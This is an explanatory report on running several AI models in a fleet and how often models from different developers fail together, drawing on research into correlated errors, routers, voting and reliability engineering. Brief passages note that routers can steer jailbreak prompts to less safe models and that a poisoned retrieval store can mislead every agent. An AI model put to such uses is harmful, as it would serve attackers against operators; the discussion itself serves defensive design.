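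The later A320, A330 and A340 could not simply switch off their flight controls. In the arrangement Bishop describes, one computer monitors another that runs different software. If they disagree by too much, that pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of software, takes over. A fault in one program therefore shuts down one pair of computers. Two different errors in a pair would at least cause a shutdown, but nearly identical errors made at the same time are dangerous because the comparison does not detect them.

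These aircraft depended on software more than any earlier airliner. Diversity gave extra confidence in that software, but Airbus did not rely on it for certification. Boeing decided against different software for its 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, which it regarded as an important defence against errors in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor. They disagreed partly about which faults to fear most, since separate teams protect against coding mistakes but can make a misunderstood requirement harder to catch.

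Diversity works better in reactor protection, because shutting down is safe. Canada's CANDU reactors have two different computer systems, each of which can trigger its own shutdown mechanism. The systems do not need to vote, and a dangerous condition goes unanswered only if both miss it. The drawback is more unnecessary shutdowns, since either system can cause one alone.

Even here, engineers cannot multiply the two failure rates. If each system misses one emergency in a thousand, both would miss the same emergency once in a million if their failures were independent, but Littlewood and colleagues insist that engineers have to measure the combined system. To be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand emergencies, engineers need about 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure. They need 46,000 for once in ten thousand and 4.6 million for once in a million. Engineers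 completed the 46,000-emergency test for the main software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the still lower failure rates that life-critical systems require.

Different programs also give no protection if the requirement is wrong, because every team will build the wrong thing. Bishop therefore suggests that diversity may help more at a higher level, between systems that work in different ways. For example, a nuclear plant has shutdown rods, boronated water and a concrete containment building, and the concrete is unaffected by a mistake in the software specification.

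## Three ways to use several models in one fleet

An operator of AI agents can give several models the same job so that one could catch another's errors, as Airbus and the designers of the CANDU reactors did with different programs. The operator can also give each model different tasks, or keep one in reserve for when another is unavailable.

Suppose a company's fleet approves or rejects invoices and can use three models, A, B and C. In a partition, each model judges a different share of the invoices. In replication, all three models judge every invoice and software compares their answers. In standby, A judges the invoices, and B takes over if A stops responding.

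| Arrangement | What it limits | Statistic that governs it | Model runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | The reach of one model's flaw | Largest share of the work on any one model | One |
| Replication | Wrong answers on individual tasks | All-wrong rate, the share of tasks on which every model fails | One for each model |
| Standby | Lost work when a model is unavailable | Joint outage rate, the share of time when every model is unavailable | One |

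### Partition

If model A has a flaw that makes it approve forged invoices, partitioning the invoices equally among three models exposes only a third of them to the flaw. The size of the largest share matters more than the number of models. A company that splits its work 70/20/10 also uses three models, but a flaw in the model with the largest share still reaches 70% of the invoices.

A partition doesn't correct mistakes. If model A wrongly approves an invoice, no other model checks it. A flaw shared by all three models still affects the whole fleet.

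A partition can also make a complete stop more likely if the operator divides the work by stage. Suppose model A reads the invoices, model B checks them and model C pays them. If any one model fails, no invoice gets through. If each has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance of a complete stop is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, compared with 5% for a single model. It is safer to keep each invoice with one model through all three stages.

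The simplest way to assign tasks is at random. With 1,000 invoices and equal odds, each of the three models would nearly always get between 290 and 380. All three would receive the same mix of easy and hard cases, so the company could compare their failure rates. A forger also couldn't know in advance which model would read a particular invoice, though sending several would raise the chance that one reached the model the forger was targeting.

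Another way is to set a fixed cap on each model's share of the work, such as 40% of the invoices. When a model reaches its cap, the next invoice goes to another model. The operator has to decide what to count, since a model with a third of the invoices could handle most of the money if those invoices come from the largest suppliers. The cap also has to hold during an outage. If one of two equal models goes down, the other must take all the work or leave half of it undone, whereas with five equal models, the remaining four only need to go from 20% to 25% each.

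### Why a router tends to undo the caps

A router is software that picks a model for each task. Its developers usually record which models answered a large set of questions correctly, then train the router to estimate each model's chance of success from the text of a new question. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, use a typical scoring rule:

score = (1 − λ) × estimated chance of success − λ × cost

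The setting λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1 and determines how much cost matters. At λ = 0, the router considers only quality and sends the task to the model with the highest score.

A router that always picks the model with the highest score turns small differences in quality into large differences in share of the work. Suppose A is right on 80% of invoices, B on 78% and C on 76%. If the router can't tell which invoices suit which model, it scores A highest every time and sends it every invoice. Compared with splitting the invoices equally, this raises accuracy from 78% to 80% and the largest share from a third to 100%.

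Real routers come close to this. Lu and colleagues tested 21 routing methods and found that they picked the model with the best overall record far more often than any other, even on hard questions where correct answers were spread more evenly across models. With more than ten times the data, a larger network and further tuning, eight routers gained only 1.24 percentage points on average and remained 13 points below a router that always chose correctly.

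*When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) tested routers that chose among eleven models. As the permitted cost rose, several routers sent nearly every question to the strongest model, GPT-4. A router that had perfect knowledge and chose the cheapest of equally good models would have used GPT-4 for less than 20% of questions. The paper then split each score into the model's overall average and a part specific to the question. In three of the four types of router examined, the average alone reproduced the preference for expensive models, while the question-specific part was close to chance. GPT-4 is now an old model, and today's leading models may be closer in quality, but a router that picks the highest-scoring model can still concentrate work on one model when its lead is small.

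A fleet's totals can also look balanced while one model handles nearly all of one kind of work. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers and found that most sent nearly all the questions from a given source to a single model. One of the six, Nadir, chose only among Anthropic's Claude models. Another, Orca, spread the questions from each source over dozens of models but had the worst accuracy for its cost. An operator that uses a router should therefore apply caps to each kind of work as well as to the whole fleet.

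Routing by content also lets outsiders influence which model they reach. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) cites a benchmark in which routers that sorted questions by category could send jailbreaking attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) to weaker, less safe models.

Operators may lose little by giving up the router. Wang and colleagues compared the commercial routers with a random draw between Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 14 settings. At equal cost, no router beat the random draw, and one was more than 10 percentage points worse. The test used single benchmark questions, so the result may not hold for agents that work for hours. The test also gives operators little reason to add a third model for accuracy alone. Even when a router was given each question's difficulty, the best pair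 of models came within one point of the best set of any size. An operator that wants more than two models will have to justify the extra ones by their ability to contain failures.

An operator can also keep the router and let it choose only among models that are below their caps. In the invoice example, capping A at 50% and sending the rest to B would lower accuracy from 80% to 79%.

### Replication and the majority vote

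In replication, each of three models proposes a decision on the same invoice without seeing the others' answers, and software compares the proposals before anyone pays. Under a majority vote, the company acts on the answer that at least two models gave. Under a stricter rule, it acts only if all three agree and otherwise sends the invoice to a person, much as the A310's flap system disconnected itself when its two programs disagreed. Three models cost roughly three times as much to run as one. A cheaper version has one model do the task and another review it.

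Suppose each model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 invoices. The table shows what happens when some of those errors fall on the same invoices and the rest are independent:

| Shared errors | Majority wrong | All three wrong | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 1 | 270 |
| A and B share 60 | 69 | 6 | 218 |
| A and B share all 100 | 100 | 10 | 180 |
| A, B and C share 60 | 65 | 60 | 115 |

When A and B share 60 errors, C is right on about 54 of those invoices but is outvoted. When they share all 100, C's vote never changes the result, so the company pays for three models and gets the same decisions it would get from A alone. A more accurate third model doesn't solve the problem. If C were wrong on only 50 invoices, and A and B still shared 60 errors, the vote would be wrong on about 66, so the company would do better to use C alone.

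Requiring all three models to agree works much better when only two of them share a flaw. In the second row, it cuts wrong decisions from 69 to 6, although a person has to review 218 invoices. In the last row, 60 wrong decisions get through because all three models agree on them. The all-wrong rate is the lowest error rate that any method of choosing among the models' answers can reach, and a majority vote's error rate can be much higher.

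In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Only five questions (1.6%) were answered wrongly by all 15 models, and at least two of those were unfair, because one depended on a document the models had not received and another was ambiguous. Yet the majority vote was right on only 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Fifteen independent voters with the same average accuracy, 75%, would have reached about 98%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, though some of that agreement was chance because each question had only three wrong options.

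More complex voting methods recover little of the loss. Kohli tried giving more accurate models more weight and estimating each model's pattern of errors. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights.

Replication works best when a correct answer is easy to recognise. If several models write a program and reliable tests can identify a version that works, only one model needs to succeed. Open-ended work is harder to compare, since two good reports rarely match word for word. The operator may then need another model to judge them, and Reid and colleagues warn that a judge can become a single point of failure. They also warn that agents that see each other's votes may conform, so the models should answer separately.

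### The Gradient Institute's guidance

The Gradient Institute calls the joint failure of a monoculture "monoculture collapse". Reid and colleagues distinguish it from conformity bias, in which agents talk each other into an error.

Agents can agree because they share a flaw, as in the fraud-detection example, so the Gradient Institute advises operators to treat unanimous agreement on new or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign. Kohli's results support this. Nine models all gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 language questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong, judged by the majority view of 100 people. Those people were often divided, so some of the 29 may be matters of opinion. Even so, nine equally accurate models with independent errors would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

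The Gradient Institute also recommends checks that work in different ways, including human review, fixed rules and AI judges with different training histories. It advises organisations to vary models, training approaches, prompts and reasoning methods, and to consider where their models came from when assessing risk. It doesn't say how much difference is enough.

For the fraud-detection case, Reid and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same transactions, including unfamiliar kinds of fraud, to see whether they all miss the same ones. This is more informative than comparing the wording of their answers, since agents can make the same mistake in different words.

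### Standby

In standby, software sends all the work to A and watches for errors or long delays. If A stops responding, the software sends new tasks to B until A recovers. Suppose each model is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at once for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each model's downtime comes from outages at a cloud host they both use, that overlap rises to about four and a half hours.

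A standby model lets the company stop using A without stopping work once somebody discovers a flaw in A. Until then, it does not limit how much of the work the flaw affects, because A normally does all of it. A standby model also does not stop confident wrong actions. An agent that approves a forged invoice returns a normal response, so nothing triggers the switch.

Switching to the backup model can itself go wrong. Pan points out in the engineering blog post *Two Model Vendors, One Feature* that a clean handover is possible only before the first model has begun to answer, and that the backup is usually the least-tested part of the system. For agents, the problem extends to half-finished tasks. If the first model pays an invoice and then goes down before recording the payment, the backup may pay it again.

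Many operators use a gateway, which is software that distributes requests among developers' models and switches between them. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which a developer's service briefly returned an error to 100 agents. The agents all retried at the same fixed interval, so each wave of retries exceeded the service's limit, and 25% of the requests failed permanently. Random delays between retries would have spread the load. A second model might not have helped, because the same synchronised requests could have overloaded it too.

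### What the models still have in common

The gateway is one of several shared components that can fail for every model at once. Others are the cloud host that runs the models, the retrieval store where agents look up documents, the library of tools they use, the orchestration layer that assigns tasks and passes results between agents, and any router or vote-counting program.

Some of these failures look like normal operation. Pandey and Singh found a gateway fault that deleted parts of a conversation when two processes updated it at the same time. Every request returned a success code, and they noticed the fault only because a separate test showed unexplained drops in the agents' consistency. Another fault merged separate tool instructions into one unreadable message, although the model had written them correctly. Their catalogue has only five entries, too few to estimate how often such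 faults occur.

All three arrangements can fail when the models read the same data. If a forger changes a supplier's bank details in the retrieval store, models A, B and C will all read the false account number. In a partitioned fleet, whichever model handles a payment will send it to the forger. A standby model will repeat the mistake, and models that vote will all approve the payment.

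## How often models from different developers make the same mistake

Models that run on separate clouds and read separate data can still give the same wrong answer. Researchers measure shared failure in two main ways. Error agreement is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The all-wrong rate is how often all the models are wrong, whether or not their answers match. Most of the large measurements use questions with known answers, which are only a proxy for what agents do, but a few from late 2026 cover agents working on software.

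### Error agreement on multiple-choice questions

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched, using only the questions both got wrong, so two good models don't look alike merely because both are usually right.

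On Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than random choice would predict. Random choice is a low baseline, because even unrelated models can pick the same wrong option if it seems plausible, and researchers disagree about which baseline to use.

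Some pairs agreed for obvious reasons. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of them a version from the same family with vision added, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 matched on 99.87%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Using those two models together would have given an operator almost no variety.

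Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to its error agreement when the others stay the same. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset that recorded it consistently.

More accurate models also agreed more in their errors. On Helm, the regression gives an error agreement of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate, which is better than roughly five models in six. That 14-point increase is about six times the increase from choosing both models from one company. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy adds about 5 points. Kim and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that some wrong answers are closer to being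 right, and better models are more likely to choose those.

### Twenty firms and one pool of applicants

For a third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models from five companies rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 jobs. They rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the regression gives a correlation of about 0.65 between their errors. Such ratings are subjective, though, and if the human rater misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly would appear to share an error.

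They used the ratings to simulate a job market in which up to twenty firms recruit for the same job and each interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If all the firms use one model, they all reject the same 75% of applicants. If twenty firms rank applicants independently at random, the chance that all of them reject a given applicant is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each of the twenty firms used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants still got no interview from any firm.

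Using different models therefore removed most of the shared rejections but left far more than independent decisions would have. Some of the applicants were probably unsuitable, and good recruiters would also have agreed to reject them, so the 20% is not a rate of shared mistakes.

In another version, each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could take only one job. Firms were most successful at hiring the applicants human raters preferred when they used the latest model from each developer. Those models agreed with each other more than randomly selected models did, but they were also more accurate, and the added accuracy helped firms more than the added agreement hurt them.

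### Correcting for accuracy

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure of agreement between two models that counts correct answers as well as mistakes. Such a measure has to account for accuracy, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions.

The measure, called CAPA, starts with observed agreement. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, adds up the products over all the options, and then averages over questions. Two models that both slightly favour an option therefore count as agreeing less than two that are both sure of it. The next step is to work out the agreement to expect by chance. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and each question has k options, then:

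chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA is 0 when models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 when they always agree. If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, their CAPA is 0.28.

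Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

Similarity also makes it less effective to have one model review another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a more capable Llama model as 67% correct. A reviewer from another developer can make the same error if it shares the first model's misconceptions.

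### Newer models and the form of their shared errors

Developers have since replaced nearly all the models in those two studies, but newer ones also share errors. In a test of AI judges, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. The leading judges were more accurate on that test, so pairing one with an open-weight model would have meant accepting a less accurate second judge.

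In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) asked 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. The average pair of models shared more errors than chance would predict, even after accounting for how strongly each question drew other models to the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou also measured how similar the models' free writing was by compressing each pair's texts jointly, because texts with similar patterns compress better together. The pairs that differed most by this measure still did not fail independently, but their excess agreement was about half that of the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, where 1 is the maximum).

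It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike over time. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that agreement beyond chance rose from 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models to 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. But the 2024 group had no leading models and the 2026 group had three, so the increase may be due to capability rather than release date. The models' agreement with human readers rose at a similar rate, which suggests the models converged partly because they improved.

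Models can make the same mistake because they all make the same natural assumption. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models agreed on a wrong answer to between four and six of 198 science questions. On one, all four gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. On another, all four set up a counting problem the same way and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. A model's confidence may not reveal such errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were mostly confident in the wrong answers they shared, although the sample was tiny.

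AI systems also made the same mistakes on medical images. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on 32 real patient cases chosen for being unusual, and all seven failed 11 of them. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. Yet the average pair of systems had the same result, pass or fail, on 74.4% of cases, only modestly more than the 66.8% expected if their failures had been independent.

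### Why pairwise correlation cannot give the all-wrong rate

A low average correlation between pairs does not guarantee that a larger set will rarely fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this with an example that needs only three models. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions, and compare two possible patterns of errors:

| Question | Wrong in pattern 1 | Wrong in pattern 2 |
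|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both patterns, each model is wrong on two of the four questions, and each pair is wrong together on exactly one, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the all-wrong rate is 0% in pattern 1 and 25% in pattern 2. An operator who compared the models only in pairs could not tell which pattern applied.

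The better pattern depends on how the operator combines the answers. If the operator can recognise a correct answer, pattern 1 is ideal because at least one model is right on every question. But a majority vote would be wrong on three of the four questions in pattern 1 and on only one in pattern 2. Operators therefore need to measure how well their planned way of combining answers performs on tasks that every model has attempted.

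Chen studied 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Chen also fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations between every pair, and it predicted only 2.3%. With 17 such problems the estimate is imprecise, but its 95% confidence interval, 3.0% to 8.1%, lies above the prediction. In a simpler version of the calculation, the prediction was accurate for two models but increasingly underestimated the rate as the set grew. A common-cause share would produce this pattern, because a few problems that defeat every model hardly affect the pairwise figures but account for most of the cases in which every model in a large set fails.

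Adding models to a set can only lower the all-wrong rate or leave it unchanged, so any three of Chen's models would have failed together on at least those 17 problems, and probably on more. However, Chen left out the "thinking" versions of models, which reason at length before answering and might have solved some of these problems.

The rates were higher on two smaller tests with 18 models. All 18 failed the same five of 63 hard programming-contest problems (7.9%). They also all failed the same ten of 79 graduate-level science questions (12.7%) when they had to write their own answers. When the science questions were multiple choice, at least one model answered each question correctly. Guessing explains at least part of the difference, because 18 models picking at random from four options would all be wrong only 0.6% of the time. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make failure by every model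 look much rarer than it is in open-ended work.

Both of the smaller results are uncertain. The confidence interval runs from 2.6% to 17.6% for code and from 6.2% to 22.0% for science. The science figure also depends on the grading, for which Chen used a panel of five AI judges. It falls to 3.8% if only one judge has to approve and rises to 24.1% if all five must.

Combining models rarely beat using the best single one on these checkable tasks. In mathematics, the best model solved 83.6% of the problems and at least one model solved 94.8%, so always picking the right model would have gained 11 points. On an easier mix of questions, where Chen could test routers, four kinds gained practically nothing over the best model. Chen also tried majority votes by every possible trio from a group of 15 models. On a harder set of questions, the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's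 best model, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Among models of similar quality, however, three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

### Forecasts of real events

Exam questions have settled answers that may appear in training data, whereas many agents have to judge what will happen next. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved by the end of 2025. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no).

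The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro compares these correlations with 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Some of the correlation comes from chance in the outcomes rather than shared misjudgement. If two forecasters each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their forecasts will be off by the same amount and in the same direction however it lands, so their errors are perfectly correlated even though neither misjudged the coin. The figures of 0.74 to 0.82 therefore do not measure the share of bad forecasts that the models had in common.

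The models may also have seen some of the answers, since many of the questions had resolved before the models' training ended. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were right with more than 95% confidence, which covered 27.1% of the questions. The average correlation on the other 414 was 0.78, almost the same as the 0.77 for the full set. The filter would miss a question whose answer only one or two of the models had seen. All three models are now well behind the best available, so the result is better evidence of how alike separately developed models can be than of how alike today's forecasters are.

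### Agents working on software

An agent takes many steps and can test and correct its work. Two models that choose the same wrong option in an exam might therefore both recover in practice, or make different mistakes along the way. Tieman and Markou note that tools, memory and contact with other agents could increase or reduce the differences between models.

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, analysed seven models that had each tried once to fix 500 real software issues using the same agent program. Of the 994 failures, 448 were on 64 issues that no model fixed. The best model fixed 76.8% of the issues, and 86.8% were fixed by at least one model.

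A second attempt by the same model might have achieved much of the ten-point gain that appears to come from using different models. Shi and Assunção simulated models that differed in overall ability but had no special strengths on particular issues, and chance alone produced a gap about as large. In repeated runs of two older Llama models on 522 issues, issue difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in results, chance for 42%, and a model's advantage on particular issues for only 4.6%. That test used weak models, and the main analysis could have missed some real specialisation. Still, to measure what a second developer's model adds, an operator should compare it with another run of the first model.

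More recent models also share many failures. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, 61 software tasks in which a simulated user added requirements and reported faults. Every model failed the same nine tasks, which accounted for 108 of the 263 failures.

The models differed much more outside that core. GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and two DeepSeek models each failed 18 tasks, including the nine that no model completed. Of each model's other nine failures, a typical pair shared three, compared with about 1.6 if those failures had been independent. There was only one task that all four failed and some other model completed. Each model attempted each task only once, so some of these differences may again be luck.

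Models that fail the same task may have made different mistakes. Feng and colleagues looked for the earliest error behind each failure. On the nine tasks that no model completed, the most common cause was parts of the program keeping inconsistent records of the same information, which accounted for only 35 of the 108 failures. In other cases, the new code didn't run, behaved wrongly or wasn't connected to the part of the program that the user would see. A reviewer could notice such differences but would get no warning from four identical wrong answers.

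Agents from different developers can also fail in the same specific ways. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of models and agent software. GPT-5.4-nano and two GLM models sometimes planned an action and then stopped without taking it. Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-Max sometimes kept researching until the run ended and never created the required file. Each example rests on four or five failures, so they show that such overlaps exist but not how common they are. They are also failures of competence, and harmful behaviour may overlap more or less.

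The open-ended tests allow a rough comparison with the common-cause share. The last column below shows how many of the best model's failures were on tasks that defeated every other model too:

| Tasks | Models | Best model fails | All models fail | Share of the best model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (Chen) | 67 | 16.4% | 5.2% | 31% |
| Contest programming (Chen) | 18 | 17.5% | 7.9% | 45% |
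| Software issues (Shi and Assunção) | 7 | 23.2% | 12.8% | 55% |
| Software features (Feng and colleagues) | 12 | 27.9% | 14.8% | 53% |

Even with a perfect way to pick out the right answer, using every model in these tests would have cut the best model's failure rate by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2. The larger reduction comes from a set of 67 models, far more than an operator is likely to run. The tasks that every model failed include those too hard for any current model and any with a faulty answer key, so their share is probably higher than the share caused by flaws the models have in common.

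## Shared difficulty, shared flaws and the choice of which models to mix

Two models can fail on the same task because they share a flaw or because the task is hard for models in general (item difficulty). If item difficulty causes most joint failures, high agreement between models is weak evidence that they are alike, and replacing one with another of the same quality will do little to reduce those failures.

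Eckhardt and Lee showed that uneven difficulty is enough to make separately written programs fail together. Suppose two unrelated models each answer 95% of the easy half of a test and 55% of the hard half correctly, with independent mistakes within each half. Each fails on 25% of the questions, and both fail on 10.25%, rather than the 6.25% expected if their mistakes were independent across the whole test. CAPA, which corrects for accuracy but not for difficulty, would be 0.21 for these two models on yes-or-no questions, even though they have no flaw in common.

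### Estimating difficulty from the results

Researchers rarely know in advance how hard a question is for a model. Item response theory, a method from exam research, estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability from the same set of answers. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied it to language models with this formula:

chance of a right answer = Φ(a × ability + d)

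The number d is higher for easier questions, and a sets how much ability matters on each question. Φ (phi) is a standard curve that turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and −1 into 16%. On a question with a = 1 and d = −1, a model of ability 1 has a 50% chance of being right, and a model of ability 0 has 16%. A computer searches for the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely.

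A residual is a model's actual result minus the formula's prediction. If the formula predicts a 90% chance that a model will answer a question correctly and the model gets it wrong, the residual is −0.9. When two models' residuals are positively correlated, the models agree more than their abilities and the questions' difficulty predict. If the correlation is zero, ability and difficulty account for all of the agreement.

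Jo and colleagues used the two public leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They compared four baselines: the one from Kim and colleagues, the one behind CAPA, a version of the formula that treats every question as equally hard, and the full formula, which accounts for differences in difficulty. The first three left clear excess correlation between models. With the full formula, the excess shrank sharply, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

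Some of that drop may come from how Jo and colleagues defined an item. In the main analysis, they treated each answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that most models chose counted as a hard item. The adjustment then removes the models' shared tendency to choose the same wrong answer, which an operator would want to detect. But the results were similar when they treated each question as a single item.

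### Why a uniform set of models can look independent

Their second experiment suggests the opposite. The difficulty estimates come from the models' own results, so they depend on which models are in the set. If ten copies of one model all get the same 80 questions right and the same 20 wrong, the formula can fit these results almost perfectly by treating the 80 as very easy and the 20 as nearly impossible. That leaves almost no residual, so a perfect monoculture shows no excess agreement. If a different model is added and gets 15 of the 20 right, the formula can no longer treat those 15 as nearly impossible, and the copies' shared failure on them shows up as excess agreement.

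Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 57 simple models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and would be expected to make similar mistakes. When the researchers analysed only the forests, they seemed uncorrelated. The correlation between the forests emerged as the researchers added other kinds of model and then 25 artificial ones with independent errors. Similarly, OpenAI's models on the Helm leaderboard showed no clear excess correlation on their own, but more appeared as the researchers added other developers' models.

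The excess correlation on Helm may therefore be low either because the models share little beyond difficulty with the same questions, or because they are so alike that their shared flaws look like question difficulty. Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation is true.

A more elaborate baseline does not solve the problem. Jo and colleagues prove that for any set of results, some baseline makes the models look independent. Three models, for example, can produce eight patterns of right and wrong answers. A baseline can sort the questions into eight types, one for each pattern, and give each model a 0% or 100% chance of success on each type. On the type that all three models fail, each has a 0% chance of success, so learning that one has failed adds no information about the others. This baseline reproduces the data exactly and leaves no excess agreement, even if the three models are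 copies of one another. In practice, when Jo and colleagues gave each model up to 64 separate abilities instead of one, the excess correlation on both leaderboards fell towards zero.

An analyst therefore has to decide which kinds of agreement to treat as expected. Jo and colleagues recommend basing that choice on a theory of how models behave rather than on how well a baseline fits, and then checking whether other reasonable baselines give the same answer. When their own baselines disagreed, they looked for an explanation by representing each model with two abilities. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters, which corresponded better to who had made the models and how than to overall accuracy or a specialism such as mathematics. Jo and colleagues took this as evidence of some real monoculture. On Helm, the question stayed open because the models still differed mainly in overall accuracy.

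### Zinner's fleet study

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) compared 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498 before adjustment for difficulty, and the median correlation between residuals after adjustment was −0.018. Zinner concludes that most of the broad agreement is consistent with shared difficulty and that high raw agreement alone is not evidence of a hidden monoculture.

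The average residual correlation of −0.018 is weaker evidence against shared flaws than it looks, because fitting the formula sets each question's difficulty so that better- and worse-than-predicted results roughly cancel across all the models. This forces the average correlation close to zero even if every model has the same flaws. The figure does suggest that typical pairs have no large extra similarity once difficulty is defined by these 395 models, but it can't rule out a flaw that nearly all of them share.

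Another limit is that only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs, about 4%, had answered enough of the same questions to compare. Zinner has published summary results but not individual answers, so outsiders can't recalculate the figures.

Zinner also gave 1,500 new questions to ten models, each reached through one fixed service, which avoided patchy coverage. After adjustment for difficulty, a small positive dependence of 0.068 (interval 0.039 to 0.093) remained between models from different families. Difficulty therefore explained most, but not all, of the agreement in this panel too.

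The developer's name was a poor guide to which models failed together, so an operator cannot measure how different its models are by counting developers. Zinner grouped models by their pattern of failures and compared the groups with the developers' families, using an index that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The index was 0.012 for the older data and −0.071 for the new panel. The older comparison covered only 127 models from six families, and Zinner warns that it does not make the developer irrelevant. Chen found that the average error correlation was slightly higher within families than between them, at 0.53 versus 0.46 on a mix of easier questions and 0.40 versus 0.38 on harder questions.

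Changing a model can still help. In two tests, substituting one model service for another reduced shared failure more than drawing on different sources of evidence did, the opposite of what Zinner had predicted. However, the substitution changed several things at once, so the benefit may not have come from switching developers.

Fleets can also fail together because of their operators' instructions. In a deliberately severe test, Zinner gave the models conflicting instructions, and joint failure became 4.3 times as common (interval 3.4 to 5.9). Milder shared errors, such as the same piece of false evidence, had mostly inconclusive effects. The severe test shows that a low residual correlation on ordinary questions doesn't rule out joint failure when every model receives the same bad instructions, but it doesn't measure how often instructions conflict this badly in real use.

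### Two decisions that need different measurements

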